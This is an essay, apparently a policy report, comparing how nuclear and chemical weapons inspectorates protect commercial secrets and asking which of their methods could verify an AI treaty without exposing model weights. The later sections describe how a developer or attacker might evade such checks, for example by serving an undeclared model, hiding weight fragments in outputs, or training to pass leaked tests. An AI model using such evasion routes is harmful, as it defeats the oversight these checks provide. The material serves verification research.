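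A fuel plant's centrifuges normally work in many parallel groups, each enriching the uranium only a little. To make weapon material, a cheat would pass the uranium gas through more machines in sequence, which means changing pipes and valves. Inspectors can therefore check the pipework without examining the machines. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide, they look for places where someone could add or withdraw uranium without declaring it, undocumented pipes leaving the area, and changes to the declared layout.

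The guide sorts activities in the hall into those that inspectors carry out, those they may watch, and those the owner should hide. It suggests a fixed walking route with visual barriers that hide the centrifuges but leave the important pipes visible. It recommends controlling where inspectors go and allows covers only if that cannot protect the secret adequately, probably because a cover over a pipe could hide a valve that inspectors are looking for.

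An inspector on the route may still be able to estimate the number of centrifuges from the length of the rows. She could then divide the plant's declared capacity by that number to find roughly how much work each centrifuge does. A competitor would want that figure, and so would a State trying to build its own centrifuges.

The visits take place at random times, several times a year, in addition to regular inspections, which are usually monthly and can stay outside the hall. If six visits fall at random in a year and a cheat needs the pipes in an illegal arrangement for 30 days, the chance of at least one visit in that period is about 40%. If he needs 90 days, it is about 82%. The visits are therefore less likely to catch fast violations, a weakness that matters more as centrifuges improve. The 2019 guide warns that some plants could now convert low-enriched uranium to weapon-usable material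 in less time than the IAEA had previously considered.

Even an unannounced inspection gives the operator a little time, because escorts have to meet the inspectors and take them to the cascade hall. A dishonest operator could use that time to close a valve or unbolt a temporary pipe, but would find it harder to remove the traces. Since 1996, IAEA inspectors have taken wipe samples inside cascade halls, and trials in the mid-1990s suggested that these samples preserve a history of the enrichment levels a plant has produced. The owners gave up some secrecy by allowing this, because the minor isotopes of uranium in a particle can also reveal something about the enrichment process.

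The firms had several reasons to accept the visits. The number was limited, and the route kept most of the technology out of view. The project also decided that the rules should apply equally to every holder of the technology, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, so no firm would have to open its hall while a rival's stayed shut. The United States had earlier addressed the same concern by offering to accept inspections at its own civil plants. The American government's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* says the offer was meant to show that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not hurt other countries' firms commercially. It calls the offer critical to gaining the acceptance of countries such as Germany and Japan.

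Boyer and colleagues point out that the 1983 approach addressed the theft of declared uranium and the production of highly enriched uranium, but not the use of undeclared feed to make extra low-enriched uranium. This gap is serious even though the extra material is no more enriched than the fuel the plant sells. Enriching natural uranium to 5% takes about 4,200 of every 5,400 units of separative work needed to reach 90%, so someone who starts from 5% has less than a quarter of the work left and can do it in a much smaller hidden plant.

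The IAEA responded with random inspections and a "mailbox", a secure file in which the operator regularly records uranium movements and which he cannot change afterwards. Inspectors arrive on a day he cannot predict and compare the file with the cylinders at the plant. An undeclared cylinder on the scales would be difficult to explain, because he has already recorded a list without it. The IAEA tested the method successfully at URENCO's plant in Gronau, Germany, after earlier trials at an American plant in the 1990s. Inspectors learn more about the plant's daily business this way, but nothing about its centrifuges.

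### Instruments that answer yes or no

Instruments can also be designed to show less. The Hexapartite project recommended that inspectors in a cascade hall use a go/no-go test, which shows only whether the uranium gas in a pipe is below 20% enrichment. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays with a characteristic energy, so a detector outside the pipe can make the check without a sample. Inspectors don't learn the exact enrichment, which at a known point in a cascade could help a specialist work out how well the centrifuges perform.

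The test cannot distinguish uranium enriched to 4% from uranium enriched to 19%. A plant licensed to make fuel at 5% could far exceed its declared limit and still pass, and its uranium would then need even less work to reach weapon grade. A cloth wiped over surfaces in the plant could reveal the difference, but only after a laboratory had analysed it.

The chemical version is blinded analysis, in which the instrument reports only matches with substances the treaty covers. It is based on Part X, which gives the State the right to restrict sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products are present. The OPCW's policy treats samples and their results as HIGHLY PROTECTED, and with blinded analysis the inspectors never see most of the results.

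Suppose the inspectors take a sample from one of the ink plant's reactors. The usual instrument for such work combines a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer:

1. An analyst dissolves the sample and heats it to a vapour, which travels through a long, thin tube. Different substances take different times to come out.
2. The spectrometer breaks the molecules of each substance into charged fragments and measures their masses. The pattern of masses works rather like a fingerprint.
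3. Software compares each pattern, and where possible the time at which the substance emerged, with a library of treaty chemicals.
4. The screen shows any match that scores above a set limit. It does not show the other patterns, including the one for the additive that makes the ink dry quickly.

The software can report a false match because different substances sometimes break into similar fragments. The risk is higher in an industrial sample, which may contain hundreds of compounds. If each of 200 harmless compounds had a 1 in 2,000 chance of resembling something in the library, about one sample in ten would produce a false alarm. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms, but the software would also miss more real agents, especially if another substance came out of the tube at the same moment and blurred the pattern. In an ordinary analysis, a chemist would look at the raw patterns and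 often spot the mistake, but blinding prevents her from seeing them.

A correct match from the software can also be inconclusive. Thiodiglycol is a raw material for the ink, but it also forms when mustard gas reacts with water, so a match for it in the drains would occur at both an honest ink plant and one making mustard gas. The inspectors would have to look for mustard gas itself or for other compounds it leaves behind, and some of those compounds may not be in a library limited to the schedules and their "appropriate" breakdown products.

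A more serious weakness is that the blinded test looks only for chemicals on a list, while the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. A State that designs a new agent knows that it will not be on the list. The nerve agents known as Novichoks, for example, were not on the schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Member States added them to Schedule 1 with effect from 2020. Before then, software restricted to scheduled chemicals could have analysed a sample containing Novichok and reported no match.

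If the firm disputes a match, it can let the analyst see the raw pattern for that one substance and keep the rest hidden. The inspected State can also ask for a designated laboratory to examine a portion of the sample, although the sample then leaves the site. A missed agent is harder to correct, because nobody knows there is anything to dispute.

### When the two sides disagree

All of these limits work only if inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer, and inspectors and owners can sincerely disagree about whether they can. A manager who knows that his covered mill grinds pigment may think a glimpse of it is enough, but the inspector sees only a large covered object in a building where she suspects someone of making nerve agent.

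In a challenge inspection, the team is supposed to start with the least intrusive method it finds acceptable and go further only as necessary. If a wipe of the floor settles the matter, the cover stays on. Otherwise the inspector can ask for more, but she cannot remove the cover herself. A State that still gives less than full access must offer another way to clear up the suspicion. It may not use its right to protect national security to hide a violation, though here too nobody can rule on that on the spot.

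A refusal has its main consequence after the inspection, when the team's report must assess how much access and cooperation it received and how far this allowed it to do its job. The team sends a preliminary version to the Director-General within 72 hours of returning to its base, and he passes it to the accuser, the accused and the Executive Council. Governments will then know that the room stayed closed and have to decide what that means, though they may well split along political lines.

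Disputes over the boundary of the site are settled more firmly. If the two sides have not agreed after 72 hours at the site, the State's version becomes final. The State gains only time from this, because its boundary must include the whole area that the accuser asked for, and the State must still provide access inside that area.

Article 7 has no such deadlines. If the IAEA thinks that a State's limits go too far, it can negotiate, and if that fails, it can decline to give the assurance the State wants. For a State with an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can reach the broader conclusion that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and States with that conclusion can qualify for less intensive routine inspections. A State that keeps a building closed risks losing this benefit at all its plants. That risk matters to a country with a large civil nuclear industry, but much less to one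 that has decided to build a bomb.

The IAEA has more control over the special accounting area, because it draws the areas for its own accounts and the paragraph provides only that one "may" be established. It can refuse to create one around a process step if it could not measure the flows in and out well enough. Access to cascade halls depends instead on arrangements that governments and the IAEA negotiate before the visits begin. Inspectors then don't have to argue about access when they arrive, but a disagreement in the negotiations can delay inspections of the hall for a long time. After the refusal at Almelo, the Hexapartite project took more than two years to agree on terms.

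## Leaks, penalties and trust

An inspector learns something about a plant even when he keeps to a fixed route past covered machines. If he later tells a rival, the firm has to rely on the inspectorate to find out and act. The OPCW has published detailed rules for handling such leaks. The IAEA has published much less, and Iran has accused it for years of letting secrets out.

### What an OPCW employee signs

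All OPCW employees sign a secrecy agreement that still applies after they leave. It forbids them to use or pass on confidential information they saw at work unless the Director-General specifically allows it. Managers must also consider employees' records on protecting information when assessing their performance.

A State receives thirty days' notice before a staff member sees its information, so it has time to raise a concern, for example that an analyst once worked for the ink plant's main rival. The policy doesn't provide for a veto. After a leak, an investigator can use the access records to list everyone who opened the ink plant's file, but not to determine which of them talked.

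### How an investigation works

Part IX of the OPCW's policy defines a breach of confidentiality as any unauthorised disclosure, regardless of intent or harm. An employee can also violate the rules without disclosing anything, by handling information in a way that creates a clear risk of it. For example, an inspector who leaves the ink plant's customer list on a train has violated the rules even if nobody reads it.

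The Director-General must investigate if the facts support a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules, or if a State alleges a breach. A firm cannot require an investigation, so the ink plant's manager again has to persuade his government to act. Investigators may then consult the firm's representatives, but only those the State nominates.

The possible consequences depend on who leaked the information:

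| Who leaked | What can follow |
|---|---|
| A serving employee | Loss of duties, access or pay during the investigation, or suspension; then discipline under the staff rules |
| A former employee | Written censure, a ban on future OPCW jobs, or loss of financial entitlements such as those from the staff savings fund |
| A government or its officials | The Director-General can ask how it handled the information and take the case to the Executive Council; the State must take appropriate legal action |
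| An observer at a challenge inspection | The State that sent him is responsible and must have effective penalties available |
| A person or company in a member State | The OPCW can call on that State to take legal action |

OPCW staff normally have immunity from prosecution for what they do in their jobs. The Director-General can waive it, even for former staff, but should consider this only if a serious breach has caused damage and the investigation has established who was responsible. A member State's courts then need jurisdiction over the case, and the accused may be able to appeal against the waiver. Prosecution is probably the only serious threat to a former inspector who has sold a recipe and no longer needs the OPCW's money or references.

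If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should issue a progress report. The full final report goes to those directly involved and to the State that complained. Other States can ask for a version without the secrets.

### The Douma documents

The best-documented breach at the OPCW concerned a chemical attack, so it is only indirect evidence about business secrets. In April 2018, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to Syria to investigate an alleged attack in Douma, and the mission released its final report on 1 March 2019. In May, a website published an OPCW inspector's differing assessment of two gas cylinders found there. According to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019), this assessment suggested that someone had placed the cylinders by hand, whereas the official report implied that they had fallen from the air. Only the Syrian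 government's side had aircraft, so the difference affected who was to blame.

The investigation ran from July 2019 to February 2020. The OPCW's Deputy Director-General led it with two outside investigators (Melono, 2020, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*). They interviewed 29 people and examined e-mails and other electronic records. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that two former inspectors, whom it calls A and B, had deliberately broken the rules.

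Inspector A asked university professors to help with his assessment, against his team leader's instructions. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material. A forensic examination found documents and images on it that the OPCW classified as HIGHLY PROTECTED at the time. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents. Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing HIGHLY PROTECTED information about Douma with its staff.

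The investigators could not prove who had sent the document to the website. Both men refused to cooperate, and A would not name the people he had shown it to.

The need-to-know rule probably worked at first. Inspector A's superiors had assigned him to inventory the HIGHLY PROTECTED information about the cylinders, so he had a reason to see it. But the grade did not physically stop him from copying the files. An inspector who legitimately held the ink plant's process settings could copy them too.

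The investigation also started late. Inspector A began working with the professors in August 2018, but the OPCW opened its inquiry eleven months later, after the assessment had appeared online. Both men had left by then, so the OPCW could no longer suspend or dismiss them. In the published report, the OPCW announced no penalty for either of them. It promised more training, yearly signed statements from staff about their duties, and a review of the rules. By 2024 it had also introduced a label, OPCW OFFICIAL, for all its unclassified material.

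The OPCW had an interest in the outcome. It called the breaches serious partly because others had used the assessment to question its competence. The two inspectors disputed its findings on Douma, and Inspector A told officials he was happy that his information was finally public. Neither man gave evidence, so the public account of their conduct is the OPCW's. I trust the forensic evidence about the drive more than the judgement of how much harm the leak did.

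The policy's definition of a breach makes no exception for good motives. That suits a firm, which loses its recipe whether the inspector disclosed it out of greed or conscience. But an inspector who believes his organisation has reached a false conclusion cannot publish the evidence without breaking the rules.

### A commission without a case

If a State is not satisfied with the Director-General's report, it can ask for the Confidentiality Commission to consider the matter. The Commission has up to 20 members, four from each of five regions, including diplomats, lawyers and technical specialists. They do not represent their governments. The OPCW's website lists the three kinds of dispute that the Commission may consider: breaches involving a State and the OPCW, disputes referred by the Conference of member States, and disputes that two States choose to bring.

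The Commission first tries to get the two sides to agree, often with the help of a smaller committee. If that fails, it writes a report with recommendations that neither side has to follow. Two States can agree in advance to accept a binding decision. The policy does not offer this option to a State in dispute with the OPCW itself, as the ink plant's government would be if the leak came from OPCW headquarters in The Hague.

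The Secretariat does not run the Commission's registry because it might be a party to such a dispute. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body also based in The Hague, runs it under an agreement signed in 1998.

The Commission seems never to have decided a case. The OPCW (2016) stated that nobody had called on it since its creation in 1997. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, still described its members as equipped to act "if called upon". The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists the Commission's rules and the reports of its first two meetings, but no decision in a dispute. The members meet to practise on invented cases. In 2024 they rehearsed conciliation and arbitration, with help from Permanent Court of Arbitration staff for the first time.

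The Director-General also reports every year to the Conference on how the Secretariat handles confidential information. The policy requires the report to cover:

- how many confidential items the Secretariat received, produced, stored and passed on;
- which items it released outside the system, and to whom;
- how many clearances it granted;
- any reported losses;
- any breaches or alleged breaches involving staff, with the investigations and action that followed;
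- staff training and changes to the rules or computer systems.

These reports let governments see whether the Secretariat is following its procedures. But they can include only the losses and breaches that somebody noticed, and the Director-General must leave out details that would reveal the secrets.

### What a harmed firm can recover

If a rival obtained the ink plant's recipe and the manager was sure that an inspector had sold it, the firm could not bring a case before the Commission. It also has no contract with the OPCW. Under paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. The policy leaves compensation to member States but does not require them to provide any.

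The firm could sue the former inspector if a court had jurisdiction and the Director-General waived the inspector's immunity, but one person probably couldn't pay for a lost market. Suing the rival may be more promising, particularly in a country with strong trade secret law, but the firm would have to prove where the rival got the recipe. The best evidence might be in the OPCW's access records, which the firm has no right to see.

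A government can fill the gap with domestic law. The American law on chemical inspections lets firms seek damages from the United States for certain wrongs by inspectors. Firms then have a defendant that can pay, and the government has a reason to take their complaints seriously. A firm in a country without such a law has to rely on its government's goodwill.

### Secrecy at the IAEA

The rules for IAEA staff are similar to the OPCW's. The Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, forbids them to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. Staff Regulation 1.06 forbids them to pass unpublished information to any person or government without permission, or ever to use it for private advantage. The duty continues after they leave, and departing staff must confirm that they are not keeping any confidential safeguards documents.

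Article 15 of the Additional Protocol also requires the IAEA to have procedures for breaches. The IAEA does not seem to publish a set of penalties as detailed as the OPCW's, so the fuel factory's manager cannot easily tell what would happen to an inspector who sold the factory's scrap figures. The manager's government can, however, withdraw its acceptance of an inspector, as Iran did after the incident with the pages from Fordow.

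Much of the public information about these rules comes from a letter that Iran sent in February 2021, when its nuclear programme was already under close inspection. The IAEA circulated it at Iran's request as INFCIRC/954, *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Circulating a letter does not mean that the IAEA agrees with it, but this one cites documents that the IAEA's Board approved in 1997. According to Iran, those documents allow a State to ask the IAEA to classify a particular document as safeguards confidential, and the IAEA may not then declassify it without that State's consent. The treaty texts leave this question open.

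### Iran's complaints

Iran made four main complaints in the letter, and they are not equally well supported.

| Iran's complaint | What is documented | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA reports and briefings contain too much detail | The reports give precise quantities of nuclear material and describe individual plants | How much detail the Board needs |
| The press sees reports before their release | News agencies often quote reports that the Board has not yet released | Who gives the reports to them |
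| The Board publishes reports without Iran's consent | Iran's agreement lets the Board publish summaries about nuclear material if the States directly concerned agree | Whether this covers reports on Iran's compliance |
| Former officials reveal secrets | The duty of secrecy continues after staff leave | Whether the former head of safeguards whom Iran names broke it; the letter gives no example |

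The IAEA may tell its Board only what its safeguards work requires, and Iran argues that reporting quantities in grams goes well beyond this. Iran's technical arrangements with the IAEA allow publication of amounts in "effective kilograms", a unit that adjusts the weight of nuclear material for its type and enrichment. But the Board has to judge whether Iran is complying, which is hard to do from rough totals. Iran accepts in its letter that the IAEA had to give the Board and the UN Security Council regular updates on the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran's argument against publication is stronger, since giving a report to the Board is different from putting it on a public website.

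The early press reports do not prove that IAEA staff leak. According to Iran, more than 1,000 people across the member States can read the IAEA's reports on GovAtom, its restricted website, including some who have left their countries' missions but still have active accounts. With that many readers, a diplomat is at least as likely a source as an inspector. Iran wanted the IAEA to send the reports only to Board members. That would reduce the number of suspects, but the Board has 35 members, and some have their own reasons to brief journalists.

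Iran also worried about armed attacks on its nuclear plants, and in 2005 it asked the IAEA to take that risk into account when deciding what to put in reports. Such attacks came in June 2025, and Iranian officials have since alleged that information from the IAEA reached Israel. The attacks do not establish this, because the main targets had been publicly known for years and Israel has its own intelligence sources.

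Among other remedies, Iran proposed a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's. Iran knew the model well because its ambassador in The Hague had become chair of the OPCW's Commission in 2017, according to the OPCW. A similar body at the IAEA could hear both sides and publish findings, such as whether a former official had disclosed anything confidential. But if it copied the OPCW's rules, it could not bind the IAEA, and it would still have to identify which of a thousand readers had spoken to a reporter.

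### What a clean record is worth

The public record contains few proven leaks by inspectors of either organisation, and I know of none in which an inspector was shown to have given a firm's secret to a competitor. This may mean the rules work, or that such leaks rarely come to light.

Suppose inspectors had leaked ten commercial secrets. If each leak had a 50% chance of being discovered, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be about one in a thousand, so a clean record would be strong evidence against ten leaks. If each had only a 5% chance, all ten would stay hidden about 60% of the time, and a clean record would be weak evidence.

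The chance for a commercial leak is probably closer to the lower figure. The Douma assessment came to light because someone wanted the public to read it, but a competitor who buys a recipe wants it kept secret, and his better ink will look like the result of his own research. The victim will probably suspect its own employees first, and with good reason, since A. Q. Khan, who stole the centrifuge designs, was an insider.

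However, the lack of known disputes suggests that chemical inspections have not caused firms frequent and obvious losses. The inspections have run since 1997, and any member State can make the Director-General investigate by alleging a breach. Governments whose firms complained loudly would have had little reason to stay silent, yet none is known to have taken a dispute to the Commission. There may still have been a few quiet losses, or cases in which a government thought a firm's suspicion too weak to justify a quarrel.

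### The drug makers and the biological weapons protocol

Good rules and a clean record may still not persuade a firm to let inspectors in. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. In the 1990s, its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and plant visits, hoping to finish it before a review conference in 2001.

The draft's secrecy rules closely followed the chemical ones. Under the text as it stood in early 2000 (Pearson and Sims 2000, *Article IV*), staff of the new organisation would sign secrecy agreements with no time limit, records of access would be kept for ten years, and a confidentiality commission would hear disputes. The draft was stricter than the OPCW's policy in one respect, because a State could refuse in writing to let a particular employee see its information. The negotiators had nearly agreed on all of this, with only four sets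 of square brackets, which mark disputed wording, left in the main article and six in its annex.

PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, still opposed routine visits to its members' plants, partly because it feared the visits would expose trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. It argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch cheats.

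The big Western chemical firms had accepted similar rules a decade earlier, in return for a say in how inspections would work. The difference may lie partly in what an inspector could carry away. A rival who got the ink plant's flow diagram would still need to build a plant. But a drug maker may depend on a microbe strain that it has spent years improving. A few living cells on a swab or a sleeve could be enough to grow more of it, and an investigation after the theft would not get the strain back.

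Fear of leaks was only one of the objections. Drug companies also had to consider the cost of visits and the damage to their reputation if inspectors appeared to suspect them of making weapons. The American government had its own biological defence work to protect. So it is hard to say how much the fear of leaks contributed to the rejection, or whether any wording on confidentiality would have changed the industry's mind.

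## Which schemes fit AI model weights

Model weights are more like the drug makers' microbe strains than the ink plant's flow diagram, because anyone who copies the weights has the finished product. A rule that protects the diagram well may therefore do little to protect the weights.

### What inspectors would need to find out

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. A new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would track AI chips and check how they are used.

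Other proposals leave the rules open and ask how inspectors could check any rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the job into four tasks:

- confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the declared work;
- confirm that declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable score on a weapons-knowledge test;
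- account for all the computing in known AI data centres;
- look for hidden data centres and hidden collections of chips.

Only the first two tasks involve the weights themselves. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence for all four tasks: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

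Nuclear inspectors' methods mostly carry over to the third task. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate States. She rated how feasible each equivalent would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. In her three worked examples, she rated a public database of open information about AI as highly feasible and voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. She gave a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre a low rating because no central body has the power to demand it.

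Her inventory lists chips, memory and cooling systems, and it would be hard to extend to weights. Nuclear safeguards centre on comparing the material a plant should have with what it actually has, so the theft of 50 kilograms of uranium from a fuel factory shows up as a shortfall. The same comparison works for chips, but it cannot detect the theft of a model by copying, because the developer still has the weights file.

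### Secrecy in the draft agreement

The draft agreement's Article X requires the inspectorate to take precautions to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets". As precedent, Scher and colleagues cite paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, which requires the IAEA to take "every precaution". The draft omits "every", perhaps by accident. On challenge inspections, inspectors may pass on only information pertinent to the agreement, which is a short version of the relevance test.

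Other clauses would worry a developer. The inspectorate may ask for the final model and for checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Article X also requires the inspectorate to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, without filtering. But under Article XIII, governments do not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Neither article refers to the other, so if an American developer handed over a checkpoint, the checkpoint's protection from the Chinese government could depend on whether a weights file was interpreted as "information relevant to compliance".

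The draft does include two rules that could make inspections safer. Inspectors are not allowed to remove data or storage devices from a training site, and they can test models at a monitored data centre instead of at the inspectorate's own premises. A developer would have good reason to insist on the monitored data centre every time. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information as a drawback of their plan, but accept it because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

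The draft would still allow people to train models, but only ones that are small by recent standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. The most valuable weights would probably belong to models that developers trained before the agreement and still run for customers. Inspectors would encounter these weights through Article VII, which allows them to rerun a data centre's declared work to check the declaration.

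### The size of the secret

Suppose a developer has a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. These figures show how long it would take to send various items out of the building at one megabyte a second:

| Item | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| The same weights, compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 5.8 days |
| A scanned flow diagram | 10 megabytes | 10 seconds |
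| A 256-bit hash of the weights | 32 bytes | 32 millionths of a second |

The file's size gives the developer some protection that the ink plant lacks. No inspector can memorise a trillion numbers, and a slow, closely watched connection gives security staff days to notice a theft. But at one gigabyte a second, copying the file takes 17 minutes, and an inspector with a portable drive does not need a network connection.

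The relevance test is useful here because inspectors need only the results of calculations that use the weights, such as whether a model gave a particular answer or what it scored on a test. Reading the weights themselves, a trillion small numbers, would not show whether the developer had broken a rule. If inspectors may ask only for the minimum their task requires, as at the OPCW and the IAEA, they can ask for those results but rarely for a copy of the weights. The draft's right to demand checkpoints probably goes further than the IAEA's rule would allow.

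A harm grade adds much less. The OPCW's highest grade covers information whose disclosure would cause serious damage, and any developer would put the weights of every commercially important model in it. If every file has the same grade, the grade does not help staff decide which files need more care. The grade also sets handling rules, such as requiring consent for copying, but these would not apply to weights if a safe rule forbade the inspectorate from holding any copy.

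Grades could still help with information about the weights, such as how many there are, which types of chip run them, when they were updated and how they scored on sensitive tests. A rival would be more interested in some of these details than others. But the records of them are ordinary papers, and the OPCW's three levels would suit them about as well as they suit the ink plant's papers. Weights that their developer has published need no grade.

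The need-to-know test is also easy to apply, because no inspector needs the weights file. The covers and marked routes used in managed access would have little to hide, since visitors cannot tell what is stored on a data centre's racks by looking at them. Managed access would matter mostly for stopping visitors from plugging anything in.

### Leaving the weights where they are

Keeping the weights on site fits much better. Requiring a furnace drawing to stay in a cabinet at the fuel factory works well for long secrets, and a weights file is extremely long.

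The IAEA can seal a drawing in a cabinet for a year because nobody needs it. Inspectors cannot lock up model weights, however, because the developer's computers use them constantly, perhaps in several data centres at once. They need another way to know that the file they examined in March is the one in use in September.

A hash can identify a file of model weights without revealing them. It is a 32-byte fingerprint that a program calculates from the whole file. Changing one weight out of a trillion produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. Inspectors can therefore take the hash home, publish it or lose it without giving a rival any part of the model. The hash could also help the developer identify a stolen copy, but only if the thief had not changed any of the weights.

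An IAEA seal shows that nobody has opened the cabinet, while a hash shows only that a particular file is the same as before. A dishonest developer could present the approved file whenever inspectors asked and serve its customers with a different one. Honest developers would also update their models often, and each update would produce a new hash that would not show how much had changed. So inspectors also have to link the file to the computation the chips are running.

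Even if nobody copies the file, weights can leak through the answers a data centre must send to its customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, considered an attacker who controls a server running the model and hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking responses. Their defence checks whether the model would really have produced those responses. They tested it on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights and concluded that strong protection would cost little, but a trillion-weight model is more than 30 times larger than any they tried. Still, the developer's security staff and a treaty inspector would want much the same check, which might make developers more willing to accept the inspector's version.

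### Pass or fail

The closest fit for weights combines on-site storage with a computer that sees everything and reports almost nothing. No inspectorate has used it, but the parts appear in several proposals. For a trillion-weight model that answers customers' questions, it could work like this:

1. Inspectors watch a program calculate the hash of the weights at the data centre, and they keep the hash.
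2. As the model works, the developer's system records a hash of each question and each answer, along with the software version and the settings. The inspectors receive these hashes at once, so the developer cannot change the records later.
3. The inspectors choose some answers at random.
4. In a sealed room on the site, a checking computer loads the weights and the chosen questions. It confirms that their hashes match the earlier ones, and it runs the model again.
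5. The computer compares the new answers with the recorded ones, reports "pass" or "fail", and erases its memory.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the repeat happens in a secure data centre that both sides oversee. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of chips that the two sides can secure together.

The number of checks needed depends on how much cheating the inspectors want to rule out, not on the size of the data centre. If 1% of the answers came from an undeclared model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one in 10,000 did, the chance would be 3%. Three hundred checks are therefore acceptable for catching a data centre that has switched to a banned model but poor for catching someone who uses one occasionally.

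The method depends on getting the same answer twice, which is hard because chips round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three-digit accuracy, 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 gives 0 if the chip adds first, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000, but 4 if it subtracts first. Such differences can build up over a long calculation until the model chooses another word. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern systems repeat their results to the last bit if the checker knows the hardware, the software versions, the weights and how the work was divided among the chips. The checker also has to know the batch size, the number of requests the chips handled together, which changes from moment to moment.

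An honest developer that did not record the batch size could fail the check. Inspectors could allow small differences, but an attacker could then hide messages in them.

The checking computer also has to be large. Scher and colleagues give the combined memory of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, as 1,280 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights would fill about 13 of them. Sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025, which is affordable for a treaty, but the computer would be close to the size at which a group of chips must be registered under the draft agreement.

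*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, which was designed for customers of private AI models and can reduce the load on the checker. AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of layers, and the provider records the numbers that pass from one block to the next, with their hashes. The checker then repeats one block at a time in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A tenth of the trillion-weight model would fit on two H100s. But the provider has to record a great many intermediate numbers, and one check covers only part of one answer.

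### The comparison with blinded analysis

The sealed computer works on the same principle as the blinded instrument at the ink plant. It processes every weight but shows the inspector only whether the answers match, so she learns what she needs without seeing the weights.

Much less can leak with weights. If someone rigged the checking computer to smuggle the model out through its reports, each "pass" or "fail" would carry one bit. The weights are eight trillion bits, so at 10,000 checks a day, smuggling them out would take more than two million years. Even a short message would risk detection, because an honest developer expects "pass" every time and a string of false failures would be hard to miss. The computer would have to report at fixed times, though, or it could also send information through the timing of its reports.

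The sealed computer can also protect the inspectors' secrets. Blinded analysis does not need to do this because the schedules of chemicals are public. Harack points out that a test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that saw the questions in advance could also train its model to pass them. If both sides load their secrets into the sealed computer and it releases only a result, neither has to show its secrets to the other.

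But both methods can miss things, because a checking computer runs only the checks that somebody thought of, just as blinded software would once have missed a Novichok agent. A "pass" after a repeat shows that the declared model gave the recorded answer, but the model could still be harmful, and the same chips could have done other work that night.

An undeclared job would be missing from the sample, just as undeclared uranium at an enrichment plant is missing from the accounts. To catch such a job, inspectors would have to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declarations with measurements such as power use, but they list the modelling and sensors for this among the unsolved problems.

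### Proofs instead of a second computer

If the developer's own machine could prove that it had run the declared model correctly, nobody would have to repeat the work. Cryptographers can already construct such proofs for any calculation. The proofs are short and quick to check but slow to make. Producing one typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). One earlier system, zkLLM, needed about 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one answer from a trillion-weight model would take about 19 hours.

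Anchuri and colleagues reduced minutes to milliseconds by checking a small random part of the calculation. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit's value follows from the values feeding into it:

*value of a unit = φ(sum of each input value × its weight)*

where φ is a fixed function. The server that runs the model first commits to all these values with a tree of hashes, so it can reveal any one of them later but cannot change it. The checker picks a unit in the last layer at random, asks for its inputs and weights, and checks the sum. Then it picks one of those inputs and does the same one layer down, until it reaches the original question, which it already knows.

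The check has to follow a whole path through the network. When Anchuri and colleagues checked single units chosen at random instead, an answer from the wrong model often passed, since the errors tended to appear only in the late layers.

The method was tested on ResNet-18, which classifies images, and Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. It caught the substitute in every comparison between models that behaved very differently. Several attempts to forge the intermediate values also failed, including a search by gradient descent, the standard method of training networks.

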